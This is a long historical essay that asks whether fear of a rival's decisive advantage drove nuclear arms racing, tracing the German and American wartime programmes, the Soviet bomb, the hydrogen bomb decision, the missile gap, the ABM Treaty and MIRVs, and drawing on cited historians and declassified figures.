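After the war, some of the scientists suggested that they had held back on principle. The British interned ten of them at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. When news of Hiroshima arrived, Weizsäcker said that they had not built a bomb because the physicists did not want to. Hahn did not believe it, and Erich Bagge thought it absurd to say this of the whole group. Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask for 120,000 men. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Walker treats the story of a principled refusal as a legend that the group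 began to create at Farm Hall.

Germany therefore had a warning about a rival and did not race. This is consistent with the claim that fear of a rival's decisive advantage is sufficient for racing, because the army had concluded that neither side could build a bomb in time to win the war. Some of the scientists were more worried. Walker believes that when Heisenberg and Weizsäcker visited the Danish physicist Niels Bohr in 1941, they were afraid of American bombs falling on Germany and hoped to learn how far the Americans had got. The officials who controlled the money were not afraid enough to act. Washington and Berlin faced the same question in the same months, and they acted differently mainly because they disagreed about whether anyone could finish a bomb before the war ended.

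### When the fear proved false

Long before they could be sure, the Allies had some evidence that Germany was not racing to build a bomb. Peierls read German physics journals early in the war and found no sign of a large project. An August 1942 report by Peierls and his colleague Klaus Fuchs also expressed little alarm. Heisenberg, Hahn and others were still publishing on unrelated subjects, which would have been odd if they were all working on an emergency weapons programme. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German effort was making no real progress, partly because Heisenberg's movements were so easy to follow. It passed this conclusion to the Americans.

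Someone who already suspects a hidden weapons programme can explain away almost any reassuring evidence. In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German atomic attack was unlikely, but said he could not treat this conclusion as final until he had an explanation for Germany's early interest in the subject and for reports that it had enough raw material. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, examined a German article that seemed to show ignorance of a crucial point and warned that the ignorance might be faked.

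Senior American officials were nevertheless becoming less afraid. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was telling them that it "had been in a serious race". Wellerstein infers from the change of tense that the German threat had become a justification for past spending.

The strongest evidence came from Alsos, an Allied mission that followed the advancing armies to seize German nuclear documents, equipment and scientists. In November 1944, after Alsos reached Strasbourg, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Groves seems to have kept some doubts until the Allies captured the remaining material and personnel the following spring.

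The Manhattan Project did not slow down after Goudsmit reached his conclusion. Two of its three large plutonium reactors started up after that, one in December 1944 and the other in February 1945. Its gaseous diffusion plant for enriching uranium received its first gas in January 1945. Germany surrendered in May. The United States tested a bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, is the only scientist known to have left the project because the German threat had gone. He had joined to deter Hitler, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. The New York Review of Books reports that security officials threatened to arrest him if he told colleagues why he was leaving. He agreed to give a family reason instead, so his departure could do little to persuade anyone else to leave.

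Rotblat later explained in *Rotblat Account* why the others stayed. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether the theory would work. Some thought a bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed the project should stop but feared for their careers. Most, in his view, had no moral objection and were content to let others decide how to use their work. This is one man's impression, and he felt strongly about the subject, but it fits what happened. Szilard, who had helped to start the project out of fear of Germany, was still in it in July 1945, when he organised a petition to restrict the bomb's use against Japan.

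The government had also found other purposes for the bomb. In June 1943 Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, told Roosevelt that the programme's emphasis would change if the intended target were Japan. Rotblat recalled Groves saying at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Popp and colleagues add that by 1944 the project had become too large and costly for anyone to consider stopping. The project no longer depended on the fear of Germany that had started the race.

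### Was it a mistake to race?

The Bulletin article calls the Manhattan Project a mistaken "sprint", like the later American build-up against a supposed Soviet lead in missiles. It argues that better intelligence in 1942 could have reduced the need for the project, freed resources for the rest of the war effort and delayed nuclear weapons everywhere, since Soviet spies would have had less to steal. Einstein later said he would "have never lifted a finger" if he had known that the Germans would fail to build a bomb, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*.

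Walker thinks that without the perceived German threat there would have been no atomic bomb in the summer of 1945. Yet the German army had decided against production only months before American production began. If he is right, a state can start racing out of fear even when its rival is not racing.

But a false belief can still be reasonable. In 1941 Germany had excellent physicists, a military uranium programme and control of the Norwegian plant that supplied its heavy water, a material used in reactors. Even a small chance that Hitler alone would have atomic bombs could justify spending 0.4% of national income. The Bulletin article accepts that the American scientists were "surely right" to push for the bomb in 1942, given how little they knew, and Wellerstein considers the fear defensible up to that year.

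The Americans' delay in investigating the German programme is harder to defend. Compton had asked for more intelligence in June 1942, but Groves did not appoint a dedicated group to study the programme until late 1943. In 1942 most of the money was still unspent, so good information might have changed the decision to build the bomb. In late 1944 it led only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, to leave the project.

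The war also limits how far the case applies elsewhere. The Allies could not negotiate limits with Hitler, and they were already attacking his programme. Norwegian saboteurs and Allied bombers eventually stopped heavy-water production in Norway. Unlike a government at peace, the Allies also had a reason to hurry even if Germany never built a bomb, because they could use one in the war. Reed asks whether the United States would have used it in Europe if it had been ready six months earlier, and Wellerstein sees some signs that Roosevelt might have.

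## The American monopoly, the Soviet bomb and the hydrogen bomb, 1945–1955

In August 1945 the Soviet Union was in the position the Allies had feared in 1942, without an atomic bomb when a rival had one. Stalin had known about the American project for years through his spies, and had reluctantly started a small one during the war. After Hiroshima he ordered a crash programme, according to a Publishers Weekly review of the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*. This is the nuclear case that best fits the claim that fear of a rival's advantage makes states race, although Stalin seems to have feared something narrower than world domination.

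### Stalin's decision

On 20 August 1945, eleven days after the bombing of Nagasaki, Stalin signed an edict that put Lavrenty Beria, his security chief, in charge of building a bomb. The edict freed the new organisation from the usual financial controls on staffing and barred outsiders from asking about its work. It also ordered Beria to find uranium abroad and collect more intelligence on atomic bombs (Soviet State Defense Committee, 1945).

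Stalin gave no reasons in the edict. Carnegie Corporation (1995), summarising Holloway, reports that before Hiroshima neither Stalin nor Beria understood how much the bomb would matter in international relations. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist spying for Moscow at Los Alamos, had already told them that the United States planned to test a bomb and use it on Japan. After Hiroshima, Stalin worried that the bomb had changed the balance of power and would let the United States shape the postwar settlement. He told Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, "Ask for whatever you like."

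Stalin seems to have expected the United States to use the bomb more to pressure the Soviet Union than to attack it. In 1946 he told the journalist Alexander Werth that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide a war. He would have said something like this in public whatever he believed. But he also admitted that the American monopoly was a threat, and predicted that it would not last.

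The timing of the Soviet project suggests that a rival's programme is not enough by itself to start a race. Stalin had good intelligence about the Manhattan Project but kept his own project small while he was fighting Germany. Like the German army in 1942, he did not act as if the bomb would matter soon, but the bombing of Hiroshima changed his mind.

After that the Soviet Union clearly raced. It had lost some 27 million people in the war, and parts of the country went hungry in 1946–47 while the bomb project's leaders got what they asked for. Holloway thinks the Soviet atomic industry would have been impossible without slave labour. The plutonium plant in the Urals dumped radioactive waste into the Techa river, which villagers downstream used for drinking water. Soviet physicists had a better bomb design of their own, but they first copied the American one that Fuchs had described, because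 they knew it worked. They tested it on 29 August 1949, though the CIA had thought mid-1953 the most likely date.

Stalin might well have wanted a bomb anyway, for the prestige it gave a great power, but the American monopoly better explains why he hurried to build one.

### A very small monopoly

The Americans, meanwhile, had let their programme decline. The table gives the official totals from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* beside the higher figures from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, compiled for a reference work.

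| Year | Official number of weapons | Gartner's number |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

The official figures are the better guide, but on either count the United States had only a few dozen bombs at most until 1948.

*Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, describes several problems that limited American bomb production after the war. The three plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, had run so hard in 1945 that their graphite cores swelled and bent the tubes inside. The army shut one down and ran the other two at reduced power. Uranium ore was scarce and came mostly from a single mine in the Belgian Congo, yet the chemical process that recovered plutonium sent the leftover uranium into waste tanks. Most of the well-known scientists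 had left Los Alamos, and the civilian teams that assembled bombs had broken up.

On 3 April 1947 David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, took a report to President Truman. The report left the number of bombs blank, and Lilienthal supplied the figure aloud. Truman was visibly shocked, and then read that none of the bombs was assembled.

The American government did not know how many bombs it had, which it would have known if it had been racing. In February 1947 Oppenheimer reviewed the programme and found "no real exploration of new weapons" in the previous seventeen months. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers then gave weapons first priority, most of them out of duty, while Enrico Fermi cited the dangerous international situation. The stockpile nearly quadrupled in 1948, helped by tests in the Pacific which showed that more efficient designs worked.

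This growth began before the Soviet Union had a bomb. The physicist Herbert York later recalled that many Americans saw the monopoly as making up for the communist countries' much larger armies. American fear of Soviet soldiers and tanks therefore contributed to vertical proliferation.

### Was the monopoly decisive?

Military planners estimated that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400 atomic bombs, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). At the end of 1946 the United States had nine bombs and only 23 working bombers that could carry them.

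The American monopoly fell well short of a decisive strategic advantage, and more bombs might not have been enough to change that. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon examined a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. They expected as many as 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40% of Soviet industry. They did not expect the Soviet government to surrender, and they thought its army could still advance into Western Europe.

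The American nuclear monopoly brought little diplomatic leverage. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, found that the bomb did not help him negotiate with Moscow. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, while the United States was still the only country with the bomb. He did not shoot down the Western planes supplying the city, however, and the bomb may have been one reason for his caution.

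The monopoly could have become decisive if it had lasted. A country with several hundred bombs and the aircraft to deliver them, facing a rival with none, would have been in a far stronger position than the United States was in 1947. So Stalin had reason to worry about what the monopoly could become, even if he was right that a few bombs could not decide a war. The United States needed a long lead to reach that position, but its monopoly lasted only four years, and it did little to build up its arsenal in the first part of that period.

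### The case for preventive war

The surest way to keep the monopoly was to destroy the Soviet programme before it produced a bomb. General Groves wrote in January 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy the atomic programme of any country it did not fully trust. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. After the Soviet test, some argued for striking before the Soviet arsenal grew. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, publicly called for a war to compel peace. A few days later General Orvil Anderson, who commanded the Air War College, told a reporter he could break up Russia's atomic bases in a week if ordered to.

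The government disowned Matthews's speech and suspended Anderson. Truman said on the radio that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. NSC-68, the secret strategy review that officials had given Truman that April, had rejected preventive war on practical as well as moral grounds. It argued that an atomic attack would not make the Kremlin give in, and that the Soviet army could then overrun most of Europe and Asia. Even a victory, it said, would leave the United States with the problem of building a tolerable peace.

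President Eisenhower took the idea of preventive war seriously for a while. In September 1953 he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that an endless and ruinously expensive arms race might force America to consider starting a war at the best moment. His administration formally rejected preventive war in 1954.

The small size of the American arsenal thus helped protect the Soviet Union while it was building a bomb, though Stalin could not have counted on American restraint in 1945. That restraint is weak evidence that a state with a truly decisive lead would also hold back, because the American government never had to decide whether to attack on moral grounds alone.

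### The attempt at international control

An agreement could also have protected Stalin. In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission on atomic energy, and Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson and Lilienthal to prepare an American proposal. The committee's consultants, led by Oppenheimer, assumed that inspectors alone could not stop a government determined to cheat. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), they proposed in March that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. National governments could run only the safer plants. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

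The consultants also planned for the possibility that the agreement would fail. They proposed spreading the authority's plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, others would have plants of their own. A government that broke the agreement would then start a new race roughly level with its rivals. This is an answer to Aschenbrenner's worry about disarming to zero.

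Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch changed it. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and no Security Council veto on atomic matters. His version returned mining and refining to private companies. He also insisted that a survey of Soviet uranium resources come first, so the Soviet Union would have revealed secrets while the United States gave up almost nothing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the United States could have abandoned the plan partway through and lost little.

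On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require existing ones to be destroyed within three months of its coming into force. Under his proposal, each government would punish its own violators and the veto would remain.

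Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to accept inspections while America still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's required America to disarm before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not building bombs. Baruch spent much of his effort trying to end the veto over punishing violators, but Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless because the only real penalty for a great power was war. In December, ten countries voted for Baruch's plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a rejection.

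Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes would have been enough. The two powers mistrusted each other, had clashing interests around the world and expected different things from an agreement. By mid-1946 American officials had given up hope of an agreement and were negotiating for propaganda. The Soviet side also wanted propaganda, as well as information about the American programme. Both countries kept working on bombs throughout the talks.

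*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (Rendall 2026) puts more weight on what leaders thought of the danger. Many scientists and some politicians believed that atomic weapons threatened civilisation, but there was no consensus. Rendall writes in a summary of the argument, *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, that Truman was "only half persuaded" of the need for international control and that Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the threat, governments had built their defences around the weapons and found them hard to give up.

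If Rendall is right, the failure is weaker evidence than it seems that fear of a rival prevents agreements. Two leaders who each believed that an arms race would probably destroy their countries might have tried harder to reach an agreement. But the evidence suggests that Stalin, who was behind and expected to catch up within a few years, simply saw little reason to let foreigners own his mines in the meantime. A fairer American offer might have tested this, but I doubt it would have changed his mind.

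### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test of August 1949 ended the monopoly, and American officials considered how to respond. One option was to make more and better fission bombs. Another was to develop the "Super", or hydrogen bomb, in which a fission bomb would set off a much larger explosion by fusing hydrogen nuclei.

The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported on 30 October that such a bomb had a better than even chance of working within five years. Its explosive power would have no natural limit, because adding fuel was cheap. All eight members present nevertheless opposed the all-out effort. They did not oppose building up the atomic arsenal, and the same report recommended studying how to produce more bomb material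 and doing more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally, since it might become "a weapon of genocide". They did not think American work on it would deter the Soviet Union from building one. But if Moscow ever used a Super, they wrote, the United States could retaliate with comparable effect using its large stock of atomic bombs. In effect, they denied that the weapon would give its owner a decisive advantage.

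In a separate annex, Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed asking other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States would probably detect a test even without inspectors, and that its atomic bombs would protect it if another country cheated. This kind of conditional restraint can work in a stag hunt, and the penalty for trusting the wrong rival would have been modest.

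Oppenheimer later softened the majority's position. In testimony printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he said the committee had told the commission that its opposition could not be "unqualified and permanent".

Supporters of the Super worried more about being without it. Lewis Strauss, an atomic energy commissioner, wrote to Truman that it was unwise to renounce a weapon that an enemy could be expected to have. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that it would be intolerable for only the Soviet Union to have the bomb. On 31 January 1950 Truman met Acheson, Lilienthal and Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, for a few minutes. By one participant's account, he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, was told they could, and said that in that case there was no choice. He announced the same day that work on the bomb would continue.

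Truman asked only whether a rival could get the weapon, whereas the committee had been arguing about what a rival could do with it. At the time nobody knew how to make a Super, and the design the advisers had considered turned out not to work. Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller found a workable design in early 1951.

The last chance to stop came in 1952, when a State Department panel on disarmament, again chaired by Oppenheimer, suggested postponing the first hydrogen bomb test and seeking an agreement with Moscow not to test such bombs at all. A test ban would need few inspectors, because other countries could detect explosions that large. The panel also objected to holding the test days before a presidential election, because it would commit Truman's successor. Senior officials rejected the proposal in October, and the test went ahead on 1 November.

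| Test | Country | Explosive power | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | United States | 10.4 megatons | A device the size of a small building, too large to use as a weapon |
| August 1953 | Soviet Union | 0.4 megatons | A bomb that an aircraft could carry, with a design that could not reach the megaton range |
| March 1954 | United States | 15 megatons | A design suitable for a deliverable bomb |
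| November 1955 | Soviet Union | 1.6 megatons | The first Soviet bomb in the megaton range, dropped from an aircraft |

According to Department of Energy figures, the combined explosive power of the American arsenal rose with the new weapons from about 50 megatons in 1952 to about 2,880 in 1955, while the number of weapons nearly tripled. A megaton is the explosive power of a million tons of TNT, about 65 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

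### Would the Soviet Union have held back?

Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, wrote in his 1990 memoirs that Stalin and Beria already understood what the weapon could do and that nothing would have dissuaded them from building it. He thought they would have taken American restraint for a trick, or for stupidity or weakness, and gone ahead in either case.

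The dates mostly support him. Sakharov had been working on the problem since 1948, well before Truman's decision, so the Soviet government did not get the idea from the Americans. But in late February 1950, less than a month after Truman's announcement, it ordered a hydrogen bomb built, so the Americans may have affected the pace of the Soviet work.

York, who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, had made a different argument in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (Scientific American, 1975). He argued that the United States could have waited safely even if the Soviet Union had not. He imagined that the United States had followed the committee's advice, kept improving its fission bombs, and begun work on the Super only after the Soviet test of August 1953. In the version he thought most probable, the Soviet Union would have tested a true superbomb in 1957 or 1958, after the United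 States, because it would have lacked the stimulus of the 1952 American test and the clues in its fallout. In the worst plausible version, the Soviet test would have come in November 1955, as it really did.

Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet weapons laboratory, later said that his scientists had learned nothing useful from the American fallout, which makes York's worst case more likely than he supposed. His argument can still hold in that case, because American fission bombs could have destroyed Soviet cities even if the Soviet Union had built the first few superbombs. In November 1952 the United States tested a 500-kiloton fission bomb, more powerful than the bomb the Soviet Union tested the following August. By the end of 1953 the United States had 1,169 nuclear weapons.

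Truman lacked York's hindsight, and he had just seen American intelligence miss the date of the Soviet atomic bomb by years. But the committee made the essential point about retaliation in October 1949, from what it knew then. Fear of falling behind explains Truman's decision to go ahead better than any advantage a hydrogen bomb would have given the Soviets.

Whether Moscow would have accepted a pledge is unknown, because neither government asked the other about an alternative. McGeorge Bundy, secretary of the 1952 panel, wrote in The New York Review of Books that "a great opportunity for workable arms control may have been missed". Sakharov's judgement counts heavily against an offer in 1950 but less against a postponement in 1952, which would have left the matter to Eisenhower and Stalin's successors. Stalin died in March 1953, four months after the American test, and his successors had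 Beria shot that December.

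## American and Soviet arsenals from the missile gap to the end of New START, 1957–2026

By the mid-1950s the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs. American bombers could easily reach Soviet cities from bases in Europe, Asia and North Africa, but the Soviet Union had few aircraft that could reach the United States. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a warhead to another continent in about half an hour. In October a rocket of the same type put Sputnik into orbit. Americans began to fear a first strike that would destroy their bombers on the ground.

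### The missile gap

President Eisenhower had asked a panel led by Rowan Gaither to study civil defence, but its report in November 1957 went further, warning that almost the whole American bomber force might be vulnerable to a surprise missile attack by 1959. The panel wanted about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, more than a year's defence budget, with over half going to fallout shelters. It also wanted 600 ICBMs by 1963, instead of 80. Eisenhower adopted only part of the programme, but the panel's conclusions leaked, and Democrats attacked him over a "missile gap".

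American intelligence agencies repeatedly forecast how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have ready in 1961:

| Date of forecast | Soviet ICBMs expected in 1961 |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 500, or by 1962 at the latest |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 |
| August 1960 | 50 (Army and Navy), 150 (CIA) or 200 (Air Force) |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Actual number | About 4 |

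The early forecasts were mostly about what Soviet factories could build, because nobody could see what they had built. In August 1960 an American satellite returned film for the first time, and the film covered more Soviet territory than all the earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined. By September 1961 satellites had photographed most of the places where analysts expected to find missiles, and the photographs showed very few.

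The first Soviet ICBM was huge and slow to fuel, so the Soviet Union built only a handful and waited for a better one. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the Americans' mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. His son Sergei later recalled that when he asked how his father could say this when the country had only two or three, Khrushchev answered that the important thing was for the Americans to believe it.

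The fear of a Soviet missile force was therefore mistaken, though reasonable in 1958. By August 1960 there was more room for doubt. The Air Force, which would operate the new American ICBMs, expected four times as many Soviet ones as the Army and Navy did, although they all had much the same evidence. Daniel Ellsberg, who was a RAND analyst at the time, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that the head of Strategic Air Command still believed in August 1961 that the Soviets had 1,000 ICBMs. The officers may have been sincere, but their estimates closely matched their services' interests.

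### Why the American build-up continued

The American build-up continued after satellite photographs had shown that there was no missile gap, which suggests that fear of Soviet missiles was not its main cause. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, said publicly that the United States could retaliate after a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could deliver in a first strike. The United States then had about 600 heavy bombers, 96 missiles on submarines and dozens of ICBMs. The Kennedy administration nevertheless went on to build 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs and a fleet of 41 submarines with 656 missiles.

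Part of the reason was domestic politics. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, was requesting 950 Minuteman missiles, while the military chiefs wanted 3,000. In *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), the journalist David Halberstam tells of a meeting at which White House advisers argued that 450 would do as much good as 950, and McNamara agreed. When Kennedy asked why he then wanted 950, McNamara said it was the smallest number he could take to Congress "without getting murdered".

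McNamara explained the build-up differently in a speech in September 1967. He said he had not known Soviet plans in 1961 and had needed to allow for a large Soviet force, and that with better information the United States would not have built so many weapons. This is partly plausible, because missiles take years to build, and a government that knows how few its rival has today can still worry about how many it will have in five years. Frisch and Peierls had made a similar argument about a German bomb. But a hedge against Soviet production doesn't explain why McNamara asked for 950 missiles if he thought 450 would be enough.

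The missiles were also only a small part of the arsenal. Between 1957 and 1960, before any of Kennedy's decisions, the American stockpile more than tripled, largely because of bomb-material plants that Truman had approved in the early 1950s. Many of the new weapons were for use against aircraft, submarines and troops, and each service wanted its own. The power of a warhead could also be rather arbitrary. York, the former weapons laboratory director, wrote in *Race to Oblivion* (1970) that officials chose one megaton for the first American ICBM because it was a round number.

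This table gives approximate stockpiles, leaving out retired warheads that await dismantlement:

| Year | United States | Soviet Union or Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 5,500 | 700 |
| 1960 | 18,600 | 1,600 |
| 1967 | 31,300 | 8,400 |
| 1975 | 27,500 | 19,000 |
| 1986 | 23,300 | 40,000 |
| 2026 | 3,700 | 4,400 |

The American figures up to 1986 are official, and the Soviet ones are outside estimates. The figures for 2026 come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a regularly updated page from the Federation of American Scientists.

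Fear helps explain the start of the Soviet build-up. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Soviet Union had a few dozen ICBMs at most, and it had to withdraw its missiles from Cuba. Soon afterwards, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again. By about 1970, the Soviet Union had as many ICBMs as the United States.

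The Soviet Union then kept building while the American total fell. In 1979 Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, told Congress, "When we build, they build; when we cut, they build." The strategist Albert Wohlstetter had already argued in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974) that American forecasts of Soviet forces in the later 1960s had mostly been too low, and that American spending on strategic forces had fallen. Both men favoured stronger American forces. Still, the two arsenals peaked nearly twenty years apart, which doesn't fit a simple account in which each side matches the other.

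The falling American total is a little misleading, because during the 1970s the United States retired short-range weapons but roughly doubled the number of warheads on its long-range missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union therefore had a buildup to respond to. But interviews with former Soviet officials in *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) suggest that Soviet arms manufacturers had enough political power to deliver more weapons than the armed forces had requested. The manufacturers could cite fear of the United States to justify more weapons long after the Soviet Union had enough missiles to retaliate.

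### Why targeting weapons has no natural limit

The number of nuclear weapons a state needs depends on what it plans to hit. In the 1960s McNamara's staff calculated that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill about 30% of the Soviet population and destroy about three-quarters of its industry. Another 400 would raise the deaths to 39% but add only about one percentage point to the industrial damage, because the first 400 would already have hit the large cities. A country that only wants to deter an attack by threatening cities can therefore stop building at some point.

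If a country wants to be able to destroy its rival's weapons, every weapon the rival adds is a new target. Suppose each side wants 200 weapons for cities plus half a weapon for each one its rival has. Both can stop at 400. If each instead wants 200 plus two weapons for every one of its rival's, to allow for misses and failures, no number will satisfy both. Starting from 200 each, they would want 600, then 1,400, then 3,000 (own calculations). Real requirements don't follow such a simple formula, since one bomb can destroy a whole airfield of bombers and a missile on a submarine that nobody can find can't be targeted.

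Planners had good reason to target Soviet weapons, since each missile destroyed on the ground might save an American city if war came. In a June 1962 speech, McNamara recommended attacking military forces and sparing cities. He soon stopped using this as a basis for deciding how much to buy, because the Air Force could use it to justify almost any number of missiles. American war plans continued to target Soviet nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) calls the requirement to defeat enemy nuclear forces a key historical driver of arms racing.

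### A shield that could make a first strike work

Missile defence raised the fear of a decisive advantage most directly, because a defence too weak to stop a full first strike might still stop retaliation from a state that had been struck first. Suppose a state has 1,000 warheads and its rival has interceptors that can stop 100. If the state attacks first, 900 warheads get through. But if the rival attacks first and destroys 90% of the state's warheads, only 100 are left to retaliate, and the interceptors could in principle stop them all.

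The Soviet Union began building a missile defence around Moscow in the early 1960s, and it eventually had 64 interceptors. Kristensen, McKinzie and Norris found in *The Protection Paradox* (2004) that by 1968 American planners had assigned more than 100 ICBMs to attack the system and its radars. The defence had therefore increased the number of warheads aimed at the Moscow region.

When President Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, McNamara told Kosygin that if the Soviet Union expanded its defences, the United States would have to expand its offensive forces to keep its ability to retaliate. By McNamara's account, Kosygin grew angry and said that defence was moral and offence immoral. His position was natural for a country that had lost so many people to a surprise attack in 1941. The exchange illustrates the security dilemma, since Kosygin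 saw the interceptors as protection and McNamara saw them as a threat.

McNamara then lost the argument at home, where Republicans were preparing to accuse Johnson of allowing a gap in missile defences. In September 1967 McNamara announced a small defence against China, in the same speech in which he explained why a large one against the Soviet Union would only feed an arms race. President Nixon redesigned the system in 1969 to protect American missile fields, and the Senate approved it by a single vote.

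Soviet leaders changed their minds over the next few years, probably because they feared that a technically stronger America would build better defences than theirs. On 26 May 1972 Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which banned defences covering a whole country. Each side could have two sites, one for its capital and one for a missile field, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. The treaty also banned interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. It restricted large radars because these would take the longest to build if a country decided to break out of the treaty. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site each. The United States completed a site in North Dakota in 1975, and Congress voted almost at once to close it.

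The ABM Treaty is strong evidence against the claim that fear of a rival's decisive advantage always leads to racing. Both governments understood that a shield could undermine their ability to retaliate, and both had started to build one, but they agreed to stop. It helped that neither gave up much, since the defences worked badly and cost more than the warheads needed to defeat them. Each side could also monitor the other's radars and launch sites by satellite, so neither had to admit inspectors. And each had enough missiles to stay secure if it discovered the other cheating, unlike the Soviet Union when it considered the Baruch Plan.

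### The race in multiple warheads

The same negotiators placed almost no limits on missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which release several warheads that can each hit a different target. The United States first tested such missiles in August 1968 and deployed them in 1970. The Interim Agreement, signed with the ABM Treaty, froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit the warheads on each missile.

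MIRVs make a first strike more attractive. If each side has 1,000 single-warhead missiles, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a silo, it can fire its entire force and destroy only half of its rival's. With ten warheads on each missile, it could attack all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800 in reserve (own calculation). The rival therefore has a reason to launch early in a crisis, before it loses its missiles. Many people regard MIRVs as among the most destabilising developments in nuclear strategy, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook.

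American officials had justified MIRVs partly as a way to saturate Soviet missile defences. This reason largely disappeared once a treaty was about to limit those defences, but other reasons remained. Greenwood, in *Making the MIRV* (1975), describes how the programme appealed to nearly everyone involved because it let the Air Force cover more targets, the Navy get past defences, and McNamara resist demands for more missiles by putting more warheads on existing ones.

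Both governments proposed a ban in April 1970. The American version included on-site inspections, which Moscow was sure to reject, and a ban on flight tests, which would have stopped the Soviet Union from catching up. The Soviet version banned production and deployment but allowed tests, so the Soviet Union could have caught up, and the United States would have had no way to check its factories. As with Baruch and Gromyko, each side offered terms that suited its own position. Counting the warheads inside a missile was difficult, but a ban on flight tests alone would have been fairly easy to monitor. The Senate had voted 72 to 6 to urge Nixon to suspend testing.

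The lead lasted about five years. By the early 1980s the United States had put about 6,600 warheads on 1,046 of its missiles, and the Soviet Union, whose missiles were larger, had put about 5,800 on 818 (own calculations from standard loadings). American hawks warned of a "window of vulnerability" in which Soviet MIRVs could destroy the Minuteman silos. A presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft pointed out in 1983 that American bombers and submarines could still retaliate. Henry Kissinger, who had run the negotiations for Nixon, had already said in 1974 that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world" when there was still time.

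Fear contributed to this race, but Washington was also reluctant to give up an advantage it already had. The United States could have stopped after its first tests and resumed if the Soviet Union began its own, which it did not do until 1973. American submarines would have protected the country in the meantime.

### The fall from 70,000 warheads

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme meant to make nuclear missiles obsolete. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, called it a bid to disarm the Soviet Union. If fear of a rival's decisive advantage always led states to race, the Soviet Union should have begun a crash programme to match it.

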